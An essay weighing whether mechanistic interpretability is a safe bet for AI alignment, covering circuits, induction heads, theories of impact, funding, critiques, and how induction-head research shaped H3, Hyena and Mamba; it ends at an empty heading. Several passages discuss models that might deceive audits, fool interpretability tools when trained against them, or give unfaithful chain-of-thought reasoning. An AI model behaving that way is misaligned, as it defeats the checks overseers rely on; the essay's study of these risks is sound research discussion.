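# Mechanistic interpretability as a safe bet in AI alignment: the case, the doubts and the revisions

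## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what would make it a safe bet?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to working back from a compiled program to source code that a person can read. Many of the field's researchers came to it through AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and alignment researchers came to see it as a safe bet. They reasoned that other safety work might backfire or come to nothing, but that understanding the network was unlikely to be a mistake. Whether the field deserved that reputation depends on what its methods can recover from a network and on what "safe" means, which people have often left vague.

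### What the builders of a network know

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. For each input, the network computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce its output.

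Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers, its vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector and leave what was there in place. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

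new x = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Researchers call the running total x the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers. In large models, a single vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

Developers can print out every weight and activation in a model, but they can't say what the numbers are for, because nobody chose them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from across the field, that developers only have to design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add and carry, but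 the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Understanding also comes in degrees. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a transformer with a single attention layer as a set of readable tables, which list how an earlier token and the current one together raise or lower the chance of each possible next token. They said no mystery remained about the algorithm, but the tables held far too much for anyone to keep in mind. They compared this to understanding what it means to query a large database.

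### Features, circuits, probes and steering vectors

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular weighted combination of many neurons). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found curve features in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each one responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. Single neurons would be easier to work with than directions, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to separate these features.

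A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into a detector for a dog's head. Zhang and colleagues give the standard test of whether a circuit is faithful. A researcher disables every connection outside the circuit, and the circuit is faithful if the network still produces the same output or does the task equally well.

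A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. A researcher might run a few thousand true and false statements through a model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, a researcher can subtract the average activations on casual text from the average on formal text, then add the difference while the model is writing, which may make its answers more formal. Such simple tools can work because, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes, a good deal of evidence suggests that language models represent many features as directions in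 their activations.

Researchers disagree about whether probes and steering vectors, which don't explain a computation, count as mechanistic interpretability. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, put probes under a separate "concept-based" approach, which starts from a human idea and looks for it in the network. They keep "mechanistic" for work that builds up from the network's parts. Sharkey and colleagues include both probes and steering vectors. The wider use is common in practice, and the choice of definition affects any verdict on the field, because a probe that catches a problem in a deployed model is a success for mechanistic interpretability only under the wider definition.

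### A worked example: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues found the induction head in transformers with only two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Given text of the form [A][B] … [A], this head raises the probability that [B] comes next, whatever A and B are. Neel Nanda, who worked on the early papers at Anthropic, gave an example on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. If an article has mentioned "James Bond" once and the model reaches a second "James", the head makes "Bond" more likely to come next.

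At each position, an attention head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current position's query with the key at every position so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and copies a mixture of the values in those proportions. Most of what it copies therefore comes from the positions whose keys best match the query.

Here the head ought to copy from "Bond". But nothing in the token "Bond" by itself records that "James" came before it, so a single head has nothing to match on, and one-layer models have no induction heads. Two heads in successive layers can manage it:

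1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of "Bond" now holds the entry "preceded by James" alongside "Bond".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the "preceded by" entries and its query from the current token. The query "James" fits the key "preceded by James", so the head's attention falls on "Bond".
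3. The head copies the value it finds there into the current position, which makes "Bond" more likely as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, so that it could not rely on phrases remembered from training, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. If the account is right, the weights that direct attention should favour matches between identical tokens, and the weights that govern copying should favour whatever token the head reads. Both did, on a summary statistic that the researchers admitted was imperfect. I find no case in ordinary testing of a researcher predicting a pattern in behaviour and then finding the mechanism for it in the weights.

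It is less clear how much induction heads explain. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together in a narrow window near the start. They said the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Nanda added on AXRP that even in two-layer models, the heads did more than strict copying. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that they did significantly better when they could match on several recent tokens instead of one.

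Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, then compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (roughly, a model's weights). In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector heads hurt performance on such tasks about as little as disabling heads at random, whereas disabling function-vector heads hurt it badly. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues came from how they measured in-context learning. They had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads do matter more in all but the smallest models. The evidence still supports the mechanism, but it supports a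 weaker claim about the mechanism's importance.

Circuit research has moved beyond toy models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

### The view from outside

The alternative is black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic acknowledged that people mostly treat AI systems this way when it announced that it had located millions of concepts inside one of its Claude models. Black-box methods work on any model, including one whose weights the tester isn't allowed to see, and they need no theory of the model's interior. To find out whether a model continues patterns, a tester could type a random string twice and watch what the model does next. This would take far less work than Elhage and colleagues' analysis, but it wouldn't show which parts of the model do the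 copying or what else those parts do.

That gap matters most for alignment when good behaviour has more than one possible cause. Nanda worried on AXRP that it may be hard to tell whether a very capable system does the right thing because it is aligned, or because it has learned to deceive or to exploit flaws in its training. If both kinds of system pass every test, a difference in their computation might still distinguish them, if somebody can find it and interpret it correctly.

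Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is part of the model's output, not a direct record of its internal computation. Anthropic has asked whether it gives the actual steps or a plausible argument for a conclusion that was already fixed. The text still has some value as evidence, because it is in plain language and easy to read, and on a long problem the model may need the written intermediate results to reach the answer at all. Activations can't omit a step that affected the answer, since they are the steps, but researchers have to translate them into human terms and may get the translation wrong.

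### Sign, size and sufficiency

In this debate, a safe bet is research expected to do good, or at worst no harm, under almost any view of how AI will develop. People have used the phrase for three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the work's overall effect is not harmful. This could be false if understanding networks helps companies build more powerful ones sooner, or if a reassuring explanation leads someone to release a dangerous model. Bereska and Gavves list capability gains and dual use among the field's risks. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that helping AI progress in general was "by far my strongest guess" for how his own work could turn out to be bad for the world, and he mentioned a new architecture that induction heads might have inspired.

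Another claim is that the work greatly reduces the danger. Nanda described a sliding scale of usefulness. If a team could spend two years searching one system for signs of misalignment, he would call that "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". A check that took a day would be more useful, and he could imagine automated checks that alignment researchers would run on their own techniques. But he granted that if the field's ambitious hopes came true, the knowledge should clearly help people improve models as well. This makes it hard to defend both claims at full strength, because the claim of harmlessness is easiest to defend for research that doesn't achieve much.

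The sufficiency claim is that interpretability alone would make advanced AI safe, or establish that it is. Nanda did not make this claim; he called the field a promising path and "not obviously the only path" to understanding these systems. Interpretability can be a safe bet without being sufficient, just as a smoke alarm can be worth buying even though it doesn't put out fires. But a mistaken belief that it is sufficient can make it do more harm than good, because a company that drops other precautions out of trust in its interpretability tools may end up in more danger than if it had never had them.

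Even if interpretability research can do no harm, it may still be a poor bet, because the people and the money have other uses. In an invented example, a funder can pay ten researchers for a year. If they worked on interpretability, they would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, with no risk of raising it. If they worked on another safety project, they would have a 90% chance of lowering it by 5 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. The second project's expected reduction is 4 in 10,000 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5), so a funder who picks interpretability because it can't do harm gives up a further expected reduction of 3 in 10,000.

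The comparison changes if the ten researchers would not have done the other project anyway, for example because they are mathematicians who like taking networks apart and would otherwise have left safety research. It also depends on how many people already work in the field, since another researcher probably adds more to a neglected field than to a crowded one. Adding a researcher to interpretability could have been an excellent choice when a few dozen people worked on it and a mediocre one later, even if the research became no more harmful.

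## Why did it come to seem almost impossible to regret?

Much of the case for interpretability as safety research goes back to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 blog post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) Hubinger was writing up his conversations with Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it described his views pretty accurately. Olah saw four ways interpretability could help, and Hubinger listed them in Olah's order of importance.

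### Olah's four routes

Olah cared most about auditing. Developers would examine the inside of a model with every tool they had before deploying it. If they found that it had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, after the golfer's free second shot. His team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both dogs and cats as a rifle. A colleague then tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. Olah hoped that methods that worked reliably in this game would also catch flaws nobody had planted. Hubinger added that the mulligan would help as long as the model wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

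Retraining a model that fails an audit is less useful if the developers don't know what went wrong. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collected the arguments for the field, and Charlie Steiner raised this objection in a comment. He said that training a model again isn't like tossing a coin again, because a team that doesn't understand its mistake will probably repeat it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's method yields a dangerous model 20% of the time, and that an audit catches half of the dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. If each retraining is a fresh draw, retraining until a model passes cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous one from 20% to about 11%. But if the same fault comes back every time and the company keeps retraining, a dangerous model eventually passes, so the chance remains 20%. The audit can still reduce the risk in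 that case if the company can find the fault or is willing to stop.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted in the same comments that stopping would achieve much. He argued that an audit makes no difference if the model is fine, and that if the company holds back a model that isn't, somebody less careful will build the same thing. Shah later decided that he had undervalued auditing, since rivals who know that a company audits its models deeply may feel less pressure to race against it.

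Deliberate design came next in Olah's order. Machine-learning researchers mostly improve their models by trial and error, keeping whatever raises a benchmark score. Olah argued that much better tools would let them work out why a model succeeds, design the next one on purpose, and know more about how it might fail. He also expected attitudes to change. Somebody who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not think to worry about a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge, they would notice when nobody had done so. Hubinger granted that this route would probably speed up capabilities, though Olah was betting that the good would outweigh the bad.

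Olah next suggested giving a model feedback on its process as well as its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. A model trained this way might learn to make the right decisions for the right reasons. Olah and his co-authors had already warned in an earlier article that if developers train a model to look right when examined with interpretability tools, it may learn to fool the tools.

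Finally, Olah imagined a microscope AI. Researchers would train a model to predict some body of data, open it up to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users all the knowledge of language that the network had picked up, rather than translations. The model would never act in the world, so this approach would avoid the dangers of AI agents. But Olah agreed that agents would probably be more competitive, so he was mostly betting on the other three routes.

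He also argued that interpretability would be useful even if complete understanding was out of reach. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he worked down from the best case to more modest ones. At best, researchers would understand a very powerful system completely and know that it wasn't lying to them. Failing that, they might understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was manipulating people. If they couldn't do that either, they would still catch some problems some of the time. And even if they couldn't rely on their tools for the final system, the problems they had caught along the way would show society roughly how common such problems were.

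I think this explains the field's reputation better than any of the four routes. Most research plans are worth little if they fail, but Olah expected even a failed attempt at full understanding to produce something useful. His reasoning depends on people knowing how much they have understood, because misplaced trust in the tools could cancel the benefit.

### Would larger models be harder to read?

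None of this would be of much use if networks became unreadable as they became more powerful. Olah conjectured that, up to a point, they would become easier to read. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because you can read the coefficients. Somewhat bigger models are hard to interpret, Olah thought, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. Even bigger models have room for the proper concepts and become clearer again. Olah expected this trend to continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become more and more alien. If he was right, interpretability would work well up to AGI and perhaps a little beyond. Hubinger thought that the later decline in interpretability might not happen if the human overseer had help from AI.

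The evidence for this curve was thin. The example in Hubinger's post is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image-recognition network. A comparison of two image networks is weak evidence about systems at or beyond human level. It also concerns how clear a network's concepts are, and a network made of clear concepts may still be far too big for anyone to understand as a whole. Olah accepted that the full explanation might be enormous. He compared it to the code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but thought people could produce such an explanation if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

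In *Interpretability*, a brief for the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah (2021) estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, far more than in any other modern network. The largest circuit they had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, more than a million times as many. Olah called this gap in scale the main weakness of the approach and hoped that regularities in the networks would help. In the early layers of an image network, for example, many neurons are rotated or resized versions of the same detector, and treating them as one family can simplify a circuit by a factor of up to 50. Even if language models allowed a similar simplification, a gap of tens of thousands of times would remain. Olah also suggested finding the parts of a model that matter for safety and auditing only those,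 which would help if those parts could be separated from the rest.

### Twenty theories of impact

By March 2022, there were more arguments for interpretability. That month, Nanda published his list of 20 theories of impact, which are proposed ways for research to reduce the risk from AI. He credited Hubinger's post as the source of several.

Many of the 20 are variations on Olah's ideas, such as auditing a finished model, looking only for deception, or stopping a training run when the model starts to go wrong. In others, alignment researchers could learn why a model gave a bad answer, predict how future systems will behave, or find real examples of failures that had existed only in theory. Several are political. Competing developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's models, regulators could require audits, and a clear case of a deceptive model might make it easier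 to agree on a slowdown. Nanda also suggested giving the tools to trusted AI systems of roughly human ability, which would then interpret more powerful ones.

Nanda said that the list took him one to three hours, and he didn't claim that all the entries were equally good. His main point was that interpretability could help in many ways, so nobody had to rely on a single fragile plan. That is a reasonable aim for a research programme, but 20 theories give less protection than they seem to, because they can fail together. If 20 unrelated routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 88%, but it would be only 10% if they all depended on the same breakthrough and that had a 10% chance. Nanda's list lies in between. Audits, regulation, trust between rivals and tools in the training process all need a method that can distinguish a safe model from a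 dangerous one. The entries about research require less, since a tool can help a scientist form hypotheses even if nobody would base a deployment decision on it.

Entry 14 is the purest form of the safe-bet view. Under the heading "Epistemic learned helplessness", a phrase for giving up on judging clever arguments, Nanda wondered whether anyone even needed a theory of impact, and in what world it would not help to understand how our black-box systems work.

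The obvious reason is that interpretability would nearly always help the person trying to make a system safe. But it would help other people too. One commenter thought a better understanding of models across machine learning would be a bad outcome, because researchers would run better experiments and remove whatever was holding their models back. Another commenter, quoting entry 14, replied that the real question was whether interpretability could also do harm. On this view, a theory of impact has to include the harms and explain why the benefits should outweigh them, so a list of benefits isn't enough. I agree, because someone could accept all 20 of Nanda's theories and still not know whether the total effect was good.

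Entry 14 also moves too quickly from the value of understanding to the value of research. Funders can only pay people to look for understanding, and those people may find little or believe they have found more than they have. The entry also leaves out what else the same researchers could have done.

The field's researchers don't seem to have put much weight on entry 14. Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate 19 of the theories, and entry 14 came fifteenth. The group ranked interpretability's usefulness to other alignment research first, microscope AI seventeenth, and trust between rival developers last. Nanda warned that the ratings were off the cuff, so I wouldn't rely on the exact order.

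### Why researchers and funders liked it

The arguments about risk were only part of the attraction. Neural networks can do things that nobody knows how to program directly, and Olah found it strange that so few people were trying to find out how. If an alien organism with the same abilities landed on Earth, he told the 80,000 Hours Podcast, biologists would be fighting each other to study it. The early findings were also fun. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, Olah and his colleagues found a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in human brains, which respond to both an actress's face and her name.

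The field was also easy to join. Hubinger reported Olah's view that interpretability would let researchers stay relevant without the computing power to train the largest models, and that many easy discoveries remained. Olah wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated networks that nobody had designed. Beginners didn't need a university course either, and as late as 2024, Bereska and Gavves found that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. By February 2023, when his AXRP episode came out, Nanda was working independently, partly on resources to help build the field.

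In his brief for Open Philanthropy, Olah recommended new features and circuits as a starter project because they carried "comparatively low research risk". A newcomer could reliably find a new feature, study the circuit behind it, and have a fairly interesting result. This made the project safe for the researcher, who was unlikely to waste a year on it, but it didn't show that the result would reduce any danger from AI. Still, a student choosing a project feels both kinds of safety at once, and I suspect the personal kind did a lot to improve the field's reputation.

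Academics need publications, and conferences mostly rewarded papers that beat the previous best score on a benchmark. To get round this, Olah founded *Distill*, a machine-learning journal that published visualisations and explanations and was enough like an ordinary journal for the work to count. Interpretability also made sense to people who had never worried about AGI. Olah's brief compares it to code review, in which programmers read each other's code because testing alone misses problems. People concerned about bias in today's products could also see the point of studying the CLIP neurons the brief mentions, which relate to race, religion, pregnancy and mental health and include an "Asian culture" neuron that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more probable.

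AI companies could support this kind of work without delaying a product or training a smaller model. Olah did his interpretability research at Google Brain, then OpenAI, and then Anthropic, so all three employed a leading advocate of the field while building more powerful systems.

Alignment researchers outside the field were also coming to favour it. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Paul Christiano, who had not worked on mechanistic interpretability himself, said he was significantly more optimistic about it than he had been four years earlier. He doubted that the tools would ever be strong enough to survive a training process that pushed against them, but he thought they would still be incredibly useful because they could give a key warning. He also expected the research to help "in unpredictable ways", which is close to Nanda's entry 14, though he gave more specific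 reasons as well.

Interpretability then attracted philanthropic funding. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* listed it as one of four research directions, alongside measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest. Applicants from academia or industry, or working independently, could request up to $1 million over up to two years. According to its grants page, Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for projects in April 2022, though an older version of the page gives $15,700,072. Both totals cover all four directions. The interpretability recipients on the older page were David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse, who all worked at universities. Open Philanthropy therefore helped bring established academics into the field while also funding other approaches to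 alignment.

### What popularity cost

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), who taught courses on AI safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the field had become too popular. At ARENA, a training programme for newcomers to AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects that June were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other technical topics. The interpretability places at MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers, were among the hardest to get, and Segerie said that some applicants lost motivation after being rejected. He partly blamed himself, because he had steered too many of his own students towards the subject.

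These figures show what beginners wanted to try in a weekend or at the end of a course, and ARENA's students presumably chose from what ARENA had taught them. Segerie was less sure that senior researchers were doing too much interpretability. Conjecture and Redwood Research had partly moved away from it, while Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had new teams and Anthropic still had its own.

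Segerie's main argument was about opportunity cost. He thought there was a more direct way to reach almost any goal on Nanda's list. Nanda had cited induction heads as evidence that interpretability could help predict sudden gains in ability. Segerie replied that researchers could see the gain by measuring a model's performance during training and asking it to copy random tokens, and that interpretability only showed which heads appeared at the same time. He added that people audited chatbots by talking to them. He thought it made more sense to work on cooperation between AI developers directly, and that a public statement on AI risk had already done more for it than interpretability probably ever would.

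He was also sceptical about microscope AI, and cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero that had found no fundamentally new ideas about chess. In a later review of his post, he mentioned a counterexample from 2023, in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that helped skilled players improve. Segerie liked the result but expected future AI systems to be able to teach people such things directly.

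Segerie would rather have seen more people working on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, attacks that test a model's defences, technical standards for regulators, and public explanation of the risks. He suggested that two YouTube channels had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. He also believed that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach, and that the research might do harm, partly by giving people a false sense of control. But he didn't want the field to close. He objected to its assumption that companies would build dangerous systems which somebody then had to align. He thought it would be better not to build them yet.

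Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He thought Segerie was using the wrong kind of reasoning for new science. He argued that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was enough reason to recommend it. Segerie preferred safe design, but Ngo thought people could only design a safe network if they understood what goes on inside it. He did agree that, on the numbers Segerie gave, junior researchers were probably focusing too much on interpretability.

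Shah, who worked at Google DeepMind, replied for himself, not the company. He saw interpretability as a bet on new affordances, meaning new things people could do with a model. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, each might be able to point to what the other was thinking about as well as to the arguments it made. Like Ngo, he didn't try to plan backwards from such uses, because he thought it very hard to predict what a few more years of work would make possible. He did want researchers to test their tools on practical tasks, since someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at them. He also asked what Segerie thought his team should do instead. Segerie had objected that interpretability was dual-use and that a model under training might learn to trick it. Shah replied that both objections seemed to apply to any technique for building aligned models, and that if Segerie really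 wanted a very long pause in AI progress, he should have argued against alignment research in general.

I find Ngo's argument persuasive as a reason for the field to exist, but much less so as a guide for funders deciding how big it should be. The history of electricity is a reason to let some people follow their curiosity, but not a way to work out how many. The same argument could be made for any young science with a chance of a breakthrough, and it relies on a selection of cases that went well.

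A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site, complained that Segerie had listed his alternatives without really arguing that they were valuable, which seems fair to me. He didn't estimate what a year spent on benchmarks or public outreach would achieve, but his opponents gave no such estimate for interpretability either. The exchange didn't refute the narrower claim that too many beginners were choosing interpretability. Nanda later said that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

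Ryan Greenblatt's comments on the same post help explain why people who knew the field well disagreed so much. He used the narrow, bottom-up definition of mechanistic interpretability, and he thought it probably had to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful at all. By his standard, researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it nearly completely. He estimated that an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He saw a clearer case for methods that start from a high-level question about the model, because they could be useful without such complete success. So he rejected Olah's reassurance that partial understanding would still be useful, at least for the kind of work Olah was best known for. Shah noted that he had a much wider category of work in mind, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

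### How large the field became

Training programmes seem to be steering fewer newcomers into interpretability. In the later review of his post, Segerie wrote that ARENA, MATS and his own programme, ML4Good, had all diversified their courses. He still thought Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done more good with their safety policies and tests of dangerous capabilities than with interpretability.

Nobody publishes a regular count of interpretability researchers or their total spending, and the public signs of growth are indirect. Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 review of the field's open problems had authors from at least a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, King's College London and several small research groups, such as Apollo Research and Decode Research. This shows how widely the field had spread, but not how many people worked in it.

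In 2021 interpretability was one of four directions in Open Philanthropy's funding plans. In 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, marking some as favourites and others as areas where it would set a high bar. Understanding the inside of models, which it called model transparency, was still among its themes, but applicants had many more alternatives.

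## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

Olah thought his research might make AI systems more capable, but he bet that the good would outweigh the bad, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He expected any such harm to come with a benefit to alignment. His reasoning compared deliberate design with automated search, in which a program tries out many designs and keeps the ones that score best. If deliberate design prevails, interpretability speeds up AI, but it also gives the world models whose makers understand them, which Olah expected to help alignment a great deal. If automated search prevails, interpretability won't help anyone build stronger models, so both the harm and that benefit disappear, though interpretability can still be used for auditing.

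The weak point is that engineers can use one finding without adopting the whole approach. If interpretability researchers discovered that transformers rely on a particular operation, an engineer could build it into a new architecture, tune the rest by trial and error, and produce a faster model that nobody understands any better than the old one. Progress would speed up without the deliberate design that was supposed to make up for it. Something close to this happened in December 2022.

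### What H3 borrowed from induction heads

Attention is expensive on long texts. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it as each token arrives:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state + D × input

Here A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that the model learns. To write the next token, the model needs only the current state, however long the text has become. But state space models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting text, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why.

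Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks, and justified the choice by citing Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a model reads 30 tokens, one of which is a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". Small attention models solved both tasks perfectly, while existing state space models failed. Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models could neither store the token that came after a particular event nor compare tokens from different places in the text.

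They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. Like attention, it computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It then combines them using two small state space models, one called "shift" and the other "diagonal":

output = query × diagonal(shift(key) × value)

For the pair "a 2", the layer can work like this:

1. The shift model holds the last few keys and moves them down one place at each step. When the layer reaches "2", the key for "a" is therefore still available.
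2. The layer multiplies that earlier key by the current value. This acts as a gate, which lets "2" through only if the token before it was "a".
3. The diagonal model stores the "2", and can keep it for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" appears again, multiplying by the query releases the stored "2".

This closely resembles the pair of attention heads that Elhage and colleagues found.

H3 did well on the artificial tasks and much better than its predecessors on real text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same web text with the same settings and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. They also tested hybrids in which two of the twelve layers used ordinary attention. The task scores in the table come from separate two-layer models.

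| Type of layer | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (ordinary transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

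On its own, H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, and the H3 hybrid beat the transformer by a full point. The most informative result is that the Gated State Spaces hybrid, with two attention layers, also beat the transformer, scoring 19.8, even though the Gated State Spaces layer did barely better than guessing on the induction-head task, where guessing scores 5%. H3 led Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points without attention but by only 0.2 with it, probably because a couple of attention layers can handle recall for the whole network, so it matters much less whether the other layers can. Someone who kept two attention layers could therefore have had nearly all of the improvement without knowing anything about induction heads.

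Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, the largest averaged 56.8% without worked examples, against 55.5% for OPT and 54.6% for GPT-Neo, two public transformers of the same size. They did not train those transformers themselves, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table. A hybrid of 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. The speed would be the main attraction for many companies, but it comes from the fixed-size state, which older state space models also had. Much of the saving in training time came from FlashConv, a new method for running the calculations efficiently on graphics chips. Neither the fixed-size state nor FlashConv depended on research into induction heads.

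### Hyena, Mamba and the hybrids

Hyena followed in February 2023. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) wanted to match attention without any attention layers. They thought this was possible partly because of evidence, including from Olsson and colleagues, that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. They chose their design using tests of recall and induction that they called "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the tests harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary.

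They used these tests to identify properties that seemed to explain attention's success. Attention does a different calculation for each input, and it can connect any two positions in a text without more parameters for longer texts. Hyena gets similar properties by alternating a long convolution, which mixes information from across the text according to a learned pattern, with multiplication by numbers computed from the input. Both operations need little computation. H3 is a special case of this scheme. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. Its central operation ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

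*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023) dealt with a more basic limitation. Older state space models updated their state by the same rule at every step, whatever the token, so they could not keep an important word and ignore filler. Gu and Dao made several of the numbers in the rule depend on the current token. They explained the idea with the induction heads task and with selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. They also simplified the block around the H3 layer. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

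Researchers still use these tasks. *Geometric SSM* (2025) tests a new state space model on the induction-head task and on a longer version, in which the model has to recognise a sequence of several tokens before recalling what followed. This is difficult for Mamba because its selection rule depends only on the current token. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and one attention layer together can solve selective copying for every possible input. In 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H also combined the two, using many Mamba-type layers and a few attention layers.

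So there is a traceable link between interpretability research and commercial language models. Olsson and colleagues made a claim about induction heads, Fu and colleagues built a test on it, and this work led to the designs that Gu and Dao improved. The later steps relied less and less on interpretability, and even the first step may have mattered less than the citations suggest.

### Would engineers have found these designs anyway?

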